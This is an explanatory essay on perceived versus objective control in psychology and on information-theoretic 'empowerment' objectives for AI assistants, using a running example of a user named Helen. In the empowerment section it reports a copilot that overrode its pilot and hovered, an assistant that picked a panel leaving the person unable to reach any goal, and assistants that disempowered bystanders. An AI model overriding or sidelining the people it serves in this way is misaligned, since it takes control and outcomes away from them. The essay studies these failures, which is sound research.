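# Perceived and Objective Control: What Psychology Implies for AI Systems Meant to Empower People

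## What is the difference between having control and feeling in control?

In psychology, control is a person's capacity to bring about outcomes they want and prevent those they do not. Psychologists distinguish objective control from perceived control. Objective control is how much a person's actions change the probability of outcomes. Perceived control is how much the person believes they can bring about or prevent those outcomes. Research on perceived control grew out of a 1966 paper by the psychologist Julian Rotter, and Reich and Infurna (2017), in *Perceived Control*, put the number of original articles that apply his ideas at 4,000 or more.

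The distinction also matters for designing AI systems, because some researchers propose training assistants to increase human "empowerment", measured as the influence of a person's actions on future states. Suppose Helen hands her banking, letters and travel to an AI assistant. She used to pay her bills on Sunday evenings, put off writing to her insurer for months, and take the same holiday every year because comparing others was tedious. The assistant now moves her savings to better accounts, gets refunds she would not have pursued, and finds her another train within a minute of a cancellation. Far more of what Helen wants gets done. Yet she feels less in charge of her affairs than before, and when the assistant is down she cannot work out which account pays the rent or how to dispute a charge on it. Whether Helen has gained or lost control depends on what "control" means.

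### Skinner's framework

Psychologists use "control" in many senses. In *A guide to constructs of control*, the developmental psychologist Ellen Skinner (1996) examined more than 100 terms and organized them by two distinctions. The first is between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. The second is between the agents, means and ends of control.

Objective control depends on actual conditions, such as whether an insurer pays more often when Helen complains and whether she is able to complain. Subjective control, also called perceived control, consists of her beliefs about those conditions. Experiences of control happen only during action. In a later chapter for Reich and Infurna, Skinner describes them as what a person feels while trying to produce an outcome. She borrows a contrast from the psychologists Chanowitz and Langer between the belief "I can do it" and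 the experience "I am making it happen."

Helen may be sure on Monday that she could get her money back from the insurer, and do nothing about it. She experiences control if she calls on Tuesday, argues, and hears the clerk give way. If an assistant wins the refund overnight, she misses that experience, even though what she believes she can do and what she can actually do may not have changed. Skinner thinks that if people have an inborn need to be effective in their dealings with the world, such experiences are the one aspect of control with unequivocally good effects. A strong belief in one's control, by contrast, can push a person into efforts that are bound to fail.

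An agent, a means and an end can be linked in three pairs. Helen is the agent, the refund is the end, and the means are whatever might produce it, such as a letter, a phone call, luck or a helpful clerk. *The Control, Agency, and Means-Ends Beliefs Interview* (Skinner, Chapman and Baltes, 1988) presents an 80-item questionnaire about school that measures beliefs about each pair separately. A control belief links the agent to the end without specifying the means ("If I want to do good in school, I can"). A means-ends belief links a means to an end, and an agency belief links the agent to a means. For example, the interviewer asks a child whether children do well because their teachers help them, which is about means and ends, and separately whether the child's own teachers help when asked, which is about access to the means. A child can answer yes to one and no to the other. The questionnaire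 came out of nine studies with more than 1,000 American and German children, and factor analyses of the answers supported separating the three kinds of belief.

The triangle helps identify which belief is missing when a person feels powerless. Suppose Helen is certain that a firm letter would persuade her insurer, but doubts that she could still write one. She has the means-ends belief but lacks the agency belief. Her neighbour, a retired clerk, knows he writes excellent letters, but he lacks the means-ends belief because he thinks the insurer throws them all away. Neither of them will write, so an observer who only counted letters could not tell the two cases apart. But they need different remedies. Practice might help Helen, while her neighbour needs a more responsive insurer, or evidence that the current one reads its letters.

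Other psychologists make the same distinction in different terms. Haidt and Rodin (1999) recount in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges* that Albert Bandura called the belief that an outcome depends on one's behaviour an outcome expectation, and the belief that one can carry out that behaviour an efficacy expectation. Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, a guide for health researchers, reduce the two beliefs to "there are effective responses for people in general" and "I can enact them". A person needs both to feel in control. Skinner applies the same logic to actual control, which requires both that a person can perform the right action and that their surroundings respond to it. She cautions that people do not multiply these beliefs together like probabilities, and that someone may hold beliefs that are not quite consistent.

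The means to an outcome need not be the person's own effort. The school questionnaire counts teachers as one of the causes of success, and Skinner notes that believing powerful others are important can add to a sense of personal control, provided the person sees them as benevolent, responsive and acting on the person's behalf. Psychologists use the term proxy control for getting an outcome through someone or something that acts for you. Relying on an assistant therefore does not by definition lower Helen's perceived control. The effect depends largely on whether she believes the assistant will do what she asks and be available when she needs it.

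Haidt and Rodin complain that research on control has narrowed to beliefs, particularly those people can consciously report. As a result, psychologists have much more evidence about what people think about their control than about how much they have. Measuring objective control requires quantifying the link between an action and an outcome.

### Contingency

The usual number is the contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). It is the probability of the outcome when the person acts, minus its probability when the person does not:

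ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome without action)

Suppose an insurer has wrongly rejected forty similar claims. Twenty customers appeal, and the insurer pays fifteen of them, a probability of 0.75. The other twenty do nothing, and the insurer pays five of them anyway, a probability of 0.25. An appeal therefore raises the chance of payment by fifty percentage points (ΔP = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50).

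A second insurer reviews every rejected claim, whether or not the customer appeals. Fifteen of the twenty customers who appeal are paid, and so are fifteen of the twenty who don't, so ΔP = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. These customers have no control over the result, even though those who appeal succeed as often as those who appeal to the first insurer.

A customer who always appeals cannot tell the two companies apart. She wins three times in four with both, and she never sees how often claims succeed without an appeal. Frequent success is therefore poor evidence of control for anyone who never tests what happens when they do nothing.

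ΔP runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no control. A negative value is useful when the aim is to prevent something. Cramer and Perreault (2006), in *Effects of Predictability, Actual Controllability, and Awareness of Choice*, give the example of a driver who lowers the chance of an accident by checking the rear-view mirror instead of a watch. The two probabilities must describe comparable cases. If customers appealed only when their claims were strong, some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.25 would come from the strength of the claims, and ΔP would overstate the effect of appealing.

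Some psychologists object that the traditional measure confuses affecting an outcome with being able to predict it. Cramer and Perreault take up an alternative definition, under which a person has actual control whenever their choice makes a difference to the outcome, even if they cannot know in advance what difference it will make. They give the example of a child who picks one of two closed hands. The child has control if only one hand holds a candy, because the choice determines whether the child gets it, but not if both hands hold one. Under this definition, a diner who orders from a menu in a language she cannot read also has control, because her choice determines what arrives even though she cannot predict what it will be.

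It seems odd to credit that diner with control over her dinner, and the formula shows why. If the candy is in the left hand and the action is "picks the left hand", ΔP is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. If the action is "tries to find the candy", the child succeeds half the time, but would also end up with the candy half the time when trying to avoid it, so ΔP is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a person who wants to run her own affairs mostly cares about the second, in which the action is trying. *The contours of control*, a philosophical analysis, makes a similar point with the example of Frankie, a batter who hits a lucky home run. Frankie got the outcome he intended but wasn't in control of it, because, according to the paper, an agent in control could do it again, even with the ball an inch higher or the arms a little more tired.

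ΔP also leaves out the time, effort and money an action takes. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* defines an environment as controllable to the extent that the available actions lead to desired outcomes quickly and reliably enough, and without too much effort or expense. Helen could always have found another train by queueing for an hour at the ticket office, so the assistant has helped her more by saving time and effort than by making her more likely to get home.

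### Four combinations

Since actual and felt control can each be high or low, there are four ways to combine them.

| | High felt control | Low felt control |
|---|---|---|
| **High actual control** | A driver steers a familiar car along an empty road. | A tenant could stop a wrongful charge with one letter, and thinks that letters are useless. |
| **Low actual control** | A lottery player picks her own numbers and expects better odds for it. | A passenger sits in a grounded aircraft, waiting for a storm to pass. |

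The driver and the passenger both judge correctly how much control they have. The tenant underestimates his control and pays a charge he did not owe. The lottery player overestimates hers, and may buy more tickets than she otherwise would. Thompson and Schlehofer call accurate judgements of control "realistic" and overestimates "unrealistic". They describe a questionnaire that tests for overestimates by asking, among other things, whether people would rather choose their own lottery numbers or let the machine do it.

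Helen does not fit in any one cell, because her actual control has two values. Her assisted control (what she can bring about with the assistant) is high, while her unassisted control (what she can bring about without it) is low and has fallen. Her feeling of being less in charge could therefore mean several things. She is right if she means that she could not manage alone, but wrong, like the tenant, if she means that she can no longer get a refund from an insurer, since she only has to ask the assistant. She may also be expressing no belief about her powers, only the absence of the experience that Skinner describes, of pushing at something and feeling it move. Her answer to a survey question about how much control she has over her life would not distinguish between these meanings.

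Felt and actual control also affect each other over time. Skinner describes a loop in which people who expect to have control take on harder tasks, persist with them and learn from the attempt, which makes them more capable. People who doubt their control avoid such tasks or try half-heartedly, so they miss the practice. If Helen's doubts lead her to keep passing awkward letters to the assistant, those doubts could become accurate even though they were mistaken at first.

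### Neighbouring terms

Four other terms lie close to perceived control, and Helen could score high on some of them and low on others.

Locus of control is a general belief that outcomes depend on oneself (internal) or on chance, fate or other people (external). Helen may still have an internal one, believing as firmly as ever that people who look after their money tend to do well. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a particular task requires, so Helen may have lost hers for disputing a bank charge but kept it for driving. Sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects, either as an immediate feeling or as a later judgement. One family of theories, which *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* describes, explains it by the match between the result a person's mind predicts and the result that follows.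 In self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, autonomy means acting in ways one endorses, which is different from acting without help. Skinner treats the need for autonomy as separate from the need for competence, which underlies perceived control. If Helen thought the arrangement over, chose it freely and would choose it again, she may be autonomous in this sense even though she no longer writes any letters herself.

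## What does an AI system trained to empower people maximise?

ΔP measures how much one action changes the chance of one outcome. People can take many actions and have many possible futures, so researchers who want to train an assistant to increase someone's control need a number that covers them all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one in *Empowerment*. They wanted a goal that would suit any animal or machine, and noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Their measure, empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can send into its own future.

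### Counting control in bits

The idea comes from communication theory. In a simple example, a sender presses one of several keys and a receiver watches a row of lamps wired to them. The mutual information between keys and lamps is how much the receiver learns, on average, about which key the sender pressed. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information depends on both the wiring and the sender's habits, because a sender who presses the same key every time tells the receiver nothing. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any pattern of key presses could produce, so it depends only on the wiring.

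For empowerment, a person's actions take the place of the keys, and the later state of the world takes the place of the lamps:

Empowerment = maximum over p(A) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the state after the sequence, and p(A) is the probability of choosing each sequence. The mutual information I(A; S) equals H(S) − H(S given A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is large when the actions lead to many different final states. H(S given A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know what the person did, so subtracting it removes the part due to chance.

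If every action has only one possible result, the second term is zero. The first term is highest when the person is equally likely to bring about each of the k distinct outcomes within reach, which gives log2 k bits. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) states this as a lemma. If Helen can reliably get to any of four towns by train, she has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over where she ends up. With eight towns, she has 3 bits. A second train to the same town doesn't increase her empowerment if only the destination counts.

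Capacity is lower when actions affect outcomes less reliably. The insurer that paid 75% of customers who appealed and 25% of those who did not (ΔP = 0.50) gives each customer about 0.19 bits, and the insurer that ignored appeals gives zero. Unlike ΔP, capacity doesn't show whether appealing helps or hurts. An insurer that paid 25% of customers who appealed and 75% of those who did not (ΔP = −0.50) would also give about 0.19 bits, because a customer who knew this could benefit by not appealing. A customer unaware of this would appeal and do worse.

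Klyubin and colleagues meant the number to describe what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does, and they summed up the implied advice as "keep your options open". They counted only effects that the agent itself can sense. In their example, a neurosurgeon may see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this does not count as your control if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly. Most later work on assistants instead measures the effect on the state of the world, so it also counts influence that the person never notices.

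### From agents to assistants

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied the measure to other people by rewarding an artificial assistant for raising a human's empowerment. They describe a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects, where a robot could either carry the person through or clear a path. Only clearing the path makes the person's own movements matter more. By the same reasoning, a refund that Helen's assistant wins overnight without asking her adds nothing directly to her empowerment, because it arrives whatever she does, though the money may give her more options later. But an assistant that contacts the insurer when she tells it to adds to her empowerment. Unlike a count of completed tasks, the measure can distinguish helping a person act from acting in their place.

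The assistant also doesn't have to guess what the person wants. In one simulation, blocks surrounded a person at the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. It estimated empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences of moves and counting the distinct end positions. The simulated person reached the goal in every trial. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, with every square as a candidate, succeeded in half of the trials because it sometimes put a block on the goal. When the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidates, one of them correct, it always succeeded and took about half as many steps as the empowerment method.

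Du and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot. They used a cruder estimate of empowerment, based on how widely ten random flights from the current position spread out. Pilots landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included this estimate, and 17% when it did not. This is one of the few studies in this line of work to measure felt control. Agreement with the statement "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" averaged 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 without, a difference that was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Pilots' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their left and right control. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept open the options that landing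 would have ended.

Random flights say little about how a particular person flies. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced capacity with effective empowerment, which drops the maximisation and uses the actions the person actually takes:

Effective empowerment at one moment = I(actual action; future state)

The training objective adds this up over time, with later moments counting for less. Suppose Helen can reach four towns on a Saturday but only ever goes to two of them, each half the time. Her empowerment over her destination is 2 bits and her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If she goes to the same town every week, her effective empowerment is zero, because an action that never varies carries no information. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares empowerment to a hiker who stays on a summit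 with many trails leading down, and effective empowerment to a hiker who walks down one of them.

The change was practical, because an assistant can collect samples of what a person does, but not of everything the person might do. The study involved no real people. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, the new method scored 91 points with a simulated cook, compared with 5 for Du's method and 69 for an assistant that moved at random.

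### The Empower method

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that complete code as a programmer types. Such assistants often begin well and then run on into decisions that belong to the programmer, who has to find and undo the wrong part. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write what is predictable and stop. It prepares each training example in four steps:

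1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model read on from the cut and give each next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, based on the text before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, for as long as the running product stays above a cutoff.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch of text after the cut, and then stop.

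The rule would work the same way on a letter. Suppose Helen has typed "Dear Sir or Madam, I", and the full letter continues "am writing to dispute".

| Next token | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| am | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| writing | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| dispute | 0.2 | 0.1296 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the assistant learns to supply the three tokens "am writing to" and then stop. This leaves Helen to choose the next word, which might be "dispute", "ask", "cancel" or "thank".

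How much it leaves to her depends on the cutoff. Ellis and colleagues used about 0.80 in their main simulations, which would end the suggestion after "writing". In their study with real programmers they used 1/16, or 0.0625, which would include "dispute" as well. The product also shrinks as a suggestion gets longer, even when no decision is near. Seven tokens with a probability of 0.9 each bring it to 0.48, so a cutoff of 0.5 would end the suggestion after six.

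Entropy limits effective empowerment, because an action cannot carry more information about the future than it has entropy. An easily predicted keystroke therefore gives the person almost no influence, and the assistant may as well type it. But an unpredictable keystroke may matter a great deal or hardly at all. A programmer's choice between "total" and "sum" as a variable name is hard to predict and changes every later line that uses the name, but the program computes the same result.

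Eighteen people tried the assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was a small language model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. When asked which assistant they would most enjoy using in practice, 78% of participants chose Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, against 6.18% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. Their ratings of how relevant the suggestions were did not differ significantly between the two assistants.

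The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, with space for notes. It had no question about whether people felt in control or felt that the program was their own work. The study also did not test what they could do alone afterwards, because the session without help came first. The preference for Empower is good evidence that people like an autocomplete tool that interrupts less, but weak evidence about empowerment in any wider sense. The study did not compare Empower with a tool trained only to make shorter suggestions.

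Simulations did include that comparison, with a second language model standing in for the programmer on 554 competition problems. Gemma solved 17.6% of the problems with a Llama assistant trained with Empower, and 7.0% with the best alternative. Gains were smaller in other pairings, and in one the success rate rose only from 19.8% to 21.8%. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant, but the full results show gains of 31% to 191% over the version trained to supply the next 20 tokens. Because the programmer was simulated, the experiment could not measure effects on people's feelings of control or their skills.

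Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in small grid worlds to maximise one user's effective empowerment. They found that a bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

### Where beliefs, skill and wishes come in

None of these objectives contains a term for how much control a person feels they have. They differ in whether and how they account for what the person believes, can do and wants.

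| Objective | Beliefs | Skill | Wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity (Klyubin and colleagues) | Absent | Only in the list of possible actions | Absent |
| Random rollouts (Du and colleagues) | Absent | Only in the list of possible actions | Only in a separate reward for the task |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Only as they affect behaviour | Only as it affects behaviour | Only as they affect behaviour |
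| Empower (Ellis and colleagues) | Only as they show in the text typed so far | Only as it shows in the text typed so far | Only as they show in the text typed so far |

Three tenants could each stop a wrongful charge with one letter. The first thinks letters are useless, the second does not know how to write one, and the third doesn't mind paying. As long as "write a letter" is on the list of things they can do, channel capacity is the same for all three as for a tenant who writes at once. The same capacity computed from a person's own beliefs, which *Active Inference* (2026) calls subjective empowerment, would distinguish the first tenant from the other two. Effective empowerment over the charge is zero for all three because none of them ever writes, so measuring it gives no more information than counting their letters.

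Empower uses even less information. The language model that estimates what is predictable is given only the code typed so far, not the problem the programmer is trying to solve. A language model also wrote the programs in the training data, so "predictable" means typical of that model's code. Neither the method nor its cutoff adjusts to the user's experience. A standard loop is a chore that the assistant can take over for a professional, but a student in the second week of a course may need to practise writing it. Empower trains the assistant to write this kind of code for her.

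These formulas also measure assisted control, because they treat the assistant's behaviour as part of the world that the person acts on. Suppose Helen's assistant writes to her insurer whenever she tells it to, and she gradually forgets how to do it herself. She can still bring about the same number of outcomes by giving instructions, so her score stays the same. Her loss of skill would lower the score only if the calculation included periods without the assistant, or if the loss began to affect the instructions she gives.

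### Control over things nobody cares about

Because the measure leaves out wishes, it also counts control that is of no use to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues noted in their first paper that if an animal in a dark place could produce a flash and see it, their measure would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. This matters little for an animal, but it can determine what an assistant chooses to give people control over.

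*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where an assistant can turn on one of two control panels for a person who has one of four goals. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person wants. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or a capacity of 9 bits. The second panel lets the person reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity therefore turns on the first panel, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal. The difference in capacity grows without limit as more switches are added to that panel.

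The authors built this example to show the failure, so it is not evidence of how common the failure is. They also compared capacity with how much a person's behaviour reveals about the goal pursued, using 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. The same situation ranked best of 50 on both measures about 58% of the time, far more often than chance. Capacity may therefore be a fair guide where most of what people can influence matters to them. That is rarely true in everyday life, where, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

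The theorems that link empowerment to getting what one wants assume that possible wishes are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Under this assumption, Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum on a person's average reward. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds with a limited number of states, then show that it fails when some wishes are more likely than others. In that case, a highly empowered position can be no help at all with the wishes people actually have.

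Effective empowerment solves part of the problem, because switches that a person never touches add nothing to it, but it does not help when the controls produce the wrong results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. One delivers the intended goal 90% of the time, and the other delivers the opposite goal just as often. If the person keeps pressing the same buttons, actions and outcomes share 0.9 bits of information in both cases, although with the second interface the person never gets what they want. Goal-based measures, such as the one proposed in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), instead count the goals a person could attain. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a study of how AI advice can erode people's control, uses channel capacity only as a sanity check, because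 a loss measured in bits does not show what people can still attain by their own standards.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the number of futures open to the couple would have a reason to interfere with their decision.

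## How far do people's beliefs about control follow the control they have?

The formal measures of empowerment leave out people's beliefs about their control. Psychologists have had questionnaires about these beliefs since the 1960s, and designers could use them. If the answers rose and fell with objective control, they would be an easy substitute for measuring it.

### The questionnaires

Rotter's theory of learning held that a reward teaches people to repeat an action only if they think the action produced it. In his theory, people form their locus of control from many such experiences and rely on it most when a situation is new to them. His 1966 scale has 23 scored pairs of statements, and people pick the statement in each pair that is closer to their own view. In one pair, the internal statement is "When I make plans, I am almost certain that I can make them work." The external one is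 that planning far ahead isn't always wise, because so much depends on luck.

A single score for beliefs about control doesn't distinguish a tenant who thinks the landlord decides everything from a neighbour who believes in fate. The psychologist Hanna Levenson therefore used separate scales for internal control, powerful others and chance. The distinction matters in practice because people can bargain with a landlord.

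In 1978 Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler published a seven-item scale to measure what they called mastery, with items such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me." Margie Lachman and Suzanne Weaver expanded it in 1998 and divided it into two parts. One, also called mastery, has items such as "I can do the things that I want to do." The other measures perceived constraints, with items such as "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do."

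The division between mastery and constraints resembles Skinner's distinction between a person's own capacities and the responsiveness of their surroundings. But Doyle and Ilardi, in *Sense of Control Requires Sense of Self*, argue that it reflects only how the items are worded, because agreeing with a mastery item always means having control and agreeing with a constraints item always means lacking it. They tested this on survey answers from 4,904 Americans. If the division were real, mastery items should better predict a weak sense of self, and constraints items should better predict hardship. Instead, the survey's five constraints items predicted both more strongly than its two mastery items did.

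### Income, education, health and age

People with more money, more schooling or better health believe only slightly more strongly that they are in control, even though they can usually bring about more of what they want. *Patterns of Perceived Control That Buffer Against Cognitive Decline* (2025), a study of people in midlife and old age, reports the following correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

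| | Mastery | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| Education | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Health | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| Age | −0.10 | 0.06 |

Income has about 4% of its variation in common with perceived constraints and about 1% with mastery. These percentages come from squaring the correlations.

Perceived constraints may track education more closely than mastery does partly because of how people answer questionnaires. *Biased by Success and Failure* (Preuss and Hennecke, 2017) notes that people with less education are more likely to agree with survey statements regardless of content. This habit would raise their scores for both mastery and constraints, hiding a lack of mastery and exaggerating constraints. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. The published correlations imply that the combined score would correlate at about 0.15 with education, 0.19 with income and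 0.25 with health.

Questions about control over one area of life can track people's circumstances better than general questions do. In the same study, the correlation between people's health and their sense of control over it was 0.43, compared with 0.16 for general mastery. General scores can also hide opposite trends in specific areas. Older people reported slightly less mastery overall, but more control over their work and finances.

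Some people who face severe hardship still have a strong sense of control. Doyle and Ilardi counted hardships such as homelessness, hunger, crime and serious illness. Among the tenth of people with the most hardship, 7.6% were in the top tenth for mastery, or sense of control, compared with 10.3% of everyone else.

However, income, education and health are only indirect measures of control. A well-paid employee may have little say over her day, while a pensioner with a modest income does mostly as he likes. Some of the weak fit with people's beliefs may therefore come from these measures rather than from people misjudging their control.

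### What happens after job loss, illness or a change in income

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence about what changes beliefs. *Two Economists' Musings on the Stability of Locus of Control* (Cobb-Clark and Schurer, 2011) compared the answers that more than 8,000 Australians gave to the Pearlin and Schooler items in 2003 and 2007. The average change was close to zero. None of the 19 kinds of life event studied was linked to a shift of more than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). Men whose finances had worsened moved 0.18 standard deviations toward believing that outside forces control their lives, and women who had a serious illness or injury moved 0.08 in the same direction. The 23 women with the most trouble over jobs and money shifted by 0.39, but that group is too small to tell us much.

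An average can stay steady while individuals move in opposite directions. The correlation between people's first and later scores was 0.605 after one year and 0.517 after four. If beliefs kept changing at the rate the first figure suggests, the correlation after four years would be about 0.13 (0.605 to the fourth power). Most of the change within a year therefore probably comes from passing moods or imprecise answers, and the underlying belief changes slowly. Poor health does not seem to change it much. In *Mastering the canvas of life* (2024), a study of people with an average age of 69, only 2 of 15 measures of physical health predicted later sense of control. One of the two, people's own rating of their health, predicted it only weakly (β = 0.08).

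The Australian analysis recorded whether people had lost a job at any time in the four years, not whether they were out of work when they answered. Preuss and Hennecke looked separately at people who were still unemployed and people who had found new work. They compared 1,452 Germans who had lost their jobs through dismissal or a plant closure with 9,152 workers who had not, weighting the second group to resemble the first. Among the 370 who were unemployed at the next survey, belief in their own control had fallen by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The 841 who had found new jobs showed no such drop. When the analysis included only job losses from plant closures, which are unlikely to result from any one worker's attitude, the drop among the unemployed was 0.28 standard deviations.

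Preuss and Hennecke conclude that unemployment distorts people's answers about control but doesn't change the underlying trait. They reason that a real change in personality would outlast unemployment and vary with its length, and they found neither pattern. But people's answers could follow the same course if they were accurately reporting the control they had. Unemployed people have less money and fewer choices, as Preuss and Hennecke note, and regain some of both when they find work. The temporary drop in reported control is a measurement problem for economists who want a stable trait, but it is also some of the best evidence that people's answers respond to their circumstances. Part of the drop could instead have arisen because people who lost confidence searched less for work and so stayed unemployed.

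Not every study finds a drop. *Maintaining perceived control with unemployment facilitates future adjustment* (Infurna, Gerstorf and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier period of the same German survey to compare 413 newly unemployed people with 413 similar people who had kept their jobs. The two groups' beliefs about control changed by about the same amount. The sample was small, but its margin of error rules out an average drop as large as 0.3 standard deviations. Preuss and Hennecke suggest that some of the unemployed group had left their jobs voluntarily, and that others had seen the loss coming and felt less in control beforehand. A later analysis of 7,908 people from the survey, *Unemployment and reemployment effects on locus of control and health*, did find that unemployment predicted a less internal locus of control.

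Experiments can show more directly whether circumstances change beliefs. Cobb-Clark and Schurer describe one in which a tax credit led welfare recipients to work more hours, and their locus of control became more internal. By contrast, the studies of cash transfers in poorer countries covered by *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* (2024) found no short-term change in locus of control, although one found a more internal locus in the long term. The difference may be because wages depend on what a person does and unconditional transfers don't. But the experiments involved very different populations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

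### Do the beliefs change the circumstances?

Beliefs about control could also affect people's circumstances, as in the loop that Skinner describes. In the study by Infurna and colleagues, people whose perceived control before losing their job was one standard deviation higher were 42% more likely to be back in work a year later. Those whose perceived control rose by one standard deviation more than average around the time of the job loss were 34% more likely to be. Infurna and colleagues suggest that such people send out more applications and make better use of their contacts.

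But feeling in control can predict finding a job without causing it. Someone with scarce skills or a well-connected family has good reason to feel in control, and would find work quickly whatever they believed. Someone with a promising interview already lined up may feel more in control because of it.

In the German data on dismissals, workers who later lost their jobs already scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than other workers on belief in their own control, as one would expect if weak belief led to dismissal. But the gap shrank to 0.07 once Preuss and Hennecke accounted for education, pay, past unemployment and other characteristics, which suggests that much of it reflected those differences between the workers.

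Wage studies have the same problem. The largest estimates that Cobb-Clark and Schurer cite link a more internal locus of control to wages about 7% higher for men and up to 10% higher for women, but higher pay may also give people more control. *Sense of Mastery Explains Social Patterning of Health* (2025) reports that mastery statistically accounts for links between education or employment and health in a large international sample. That could be because control beliefs turn social advantages into better health, or because good health makes people feel more in control. None of these studies changed people's beliefs while keeping their circumstances the same, so the evidence that belief itself improves outcomes is weaker than the correlations suggest.

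### When an external answer is accurate

Patricia Gurin and colleagues argued in a 1969 study of Black students in the United States that external answers on Rotter's scale could reflect a realistic view of the obstacles. They found that the students distinguished between control over their own lives and what determines success in society. Most of Rotter's items are about society, so a student who correctly reported that employers discriminated would get a more external score. Rotter's scale has encouraged the view that internal answers are healthier, but Gurin and colleagues argued that blaming discrimination instead of oneself might even be motivating.

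*Internal-External Control and Competent and Innovative Behavior Among Negro College Students* (Lao, 1970) further tested the distinction between students' beliefs about their own control and their beliefs about why some Black people do badly in life. It analysed answers from 1,493 men at ten Black colleges in the Deep South. Questions about personal control asked, for instance, whether students could make their plans work. Other questions asked whether those who did badly had lacked preparation, or had been well trained but seen the opportunities go to whites. The two sets of answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

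Students who believed they had more personal control had higher grades and test scores. Blaming discrimination was not significantly related to either, but students who blamed it took part in civil rights activities somewhat more often and much preferred collective action to self-improvement as a remedy. Lao had expected this to hold mainly for students who thought discrimination could be ended, but the results did not support that. The study was a survey, so it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the grades or the activism.

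The case for internal beliefs whatever the facts is that people who expect to fail don't try, and so miss the chances they do have. The insurers described earlier show where this is right. A customer who doesn't know whether her insurer responds to appeals should probably write anyway, because a letter costs little and might work. With an insurer that ignores appeals, the same belief only wastes her time, and if she thinks everyone gets what they deserve, she may also blame herself for the refusal. Campaigning with other customers for a better complaints procedure might help more, but she has little reason to do so unless she sees that the procedure is at fault. (Whether it helps to overestimate one's control is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory.)

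Lao's results suggest that people can hold both beliefs, since a student could be confident in his own plans and still think the system unfair. Believing that others hold power can also be useful. *Adaptation and Validation of the Perceived Control in Unemployment Scale* reports that unemployed people who believed in the control of powerful others found jobs faster. The paper suggests that job seekers really do depend on employers, agencies and contacts, and do better if they rely on them.

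### What a score says about one person

Suppose Helen fills in the mastery and constraints scale after her AI assistant has run her affairs for a year. The item "I can do the things that I want to do" doesn't specify whether to count things she can do only with its help. She may disagree that "other people determine most of what I can and cannot do" because the assistant is not a person. If she agrees that life is often beyond her control, she may mean either that she lacks the ability or that the world does not respond to what she does. Doyle and Ilardi point out that items of this kind allow both readings.

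The assistant's designers therefore couldn't learn from a low score what had gone wrong. They would have good reason to look for a cause if many users' scores fell soon after they adopted the assistant, while those of similar people without it did not. Unchanged scores would be only weak evidence that users had kept their control. Serious illness or injury moved the Australian women's scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so an assistant could take away a good deal of people's actual control with hardly any effect on the average. To find out whether Helen can still dispute a bank charge, the designers would do better to ask her about doing that task with and without the assistant, and then watch her try.

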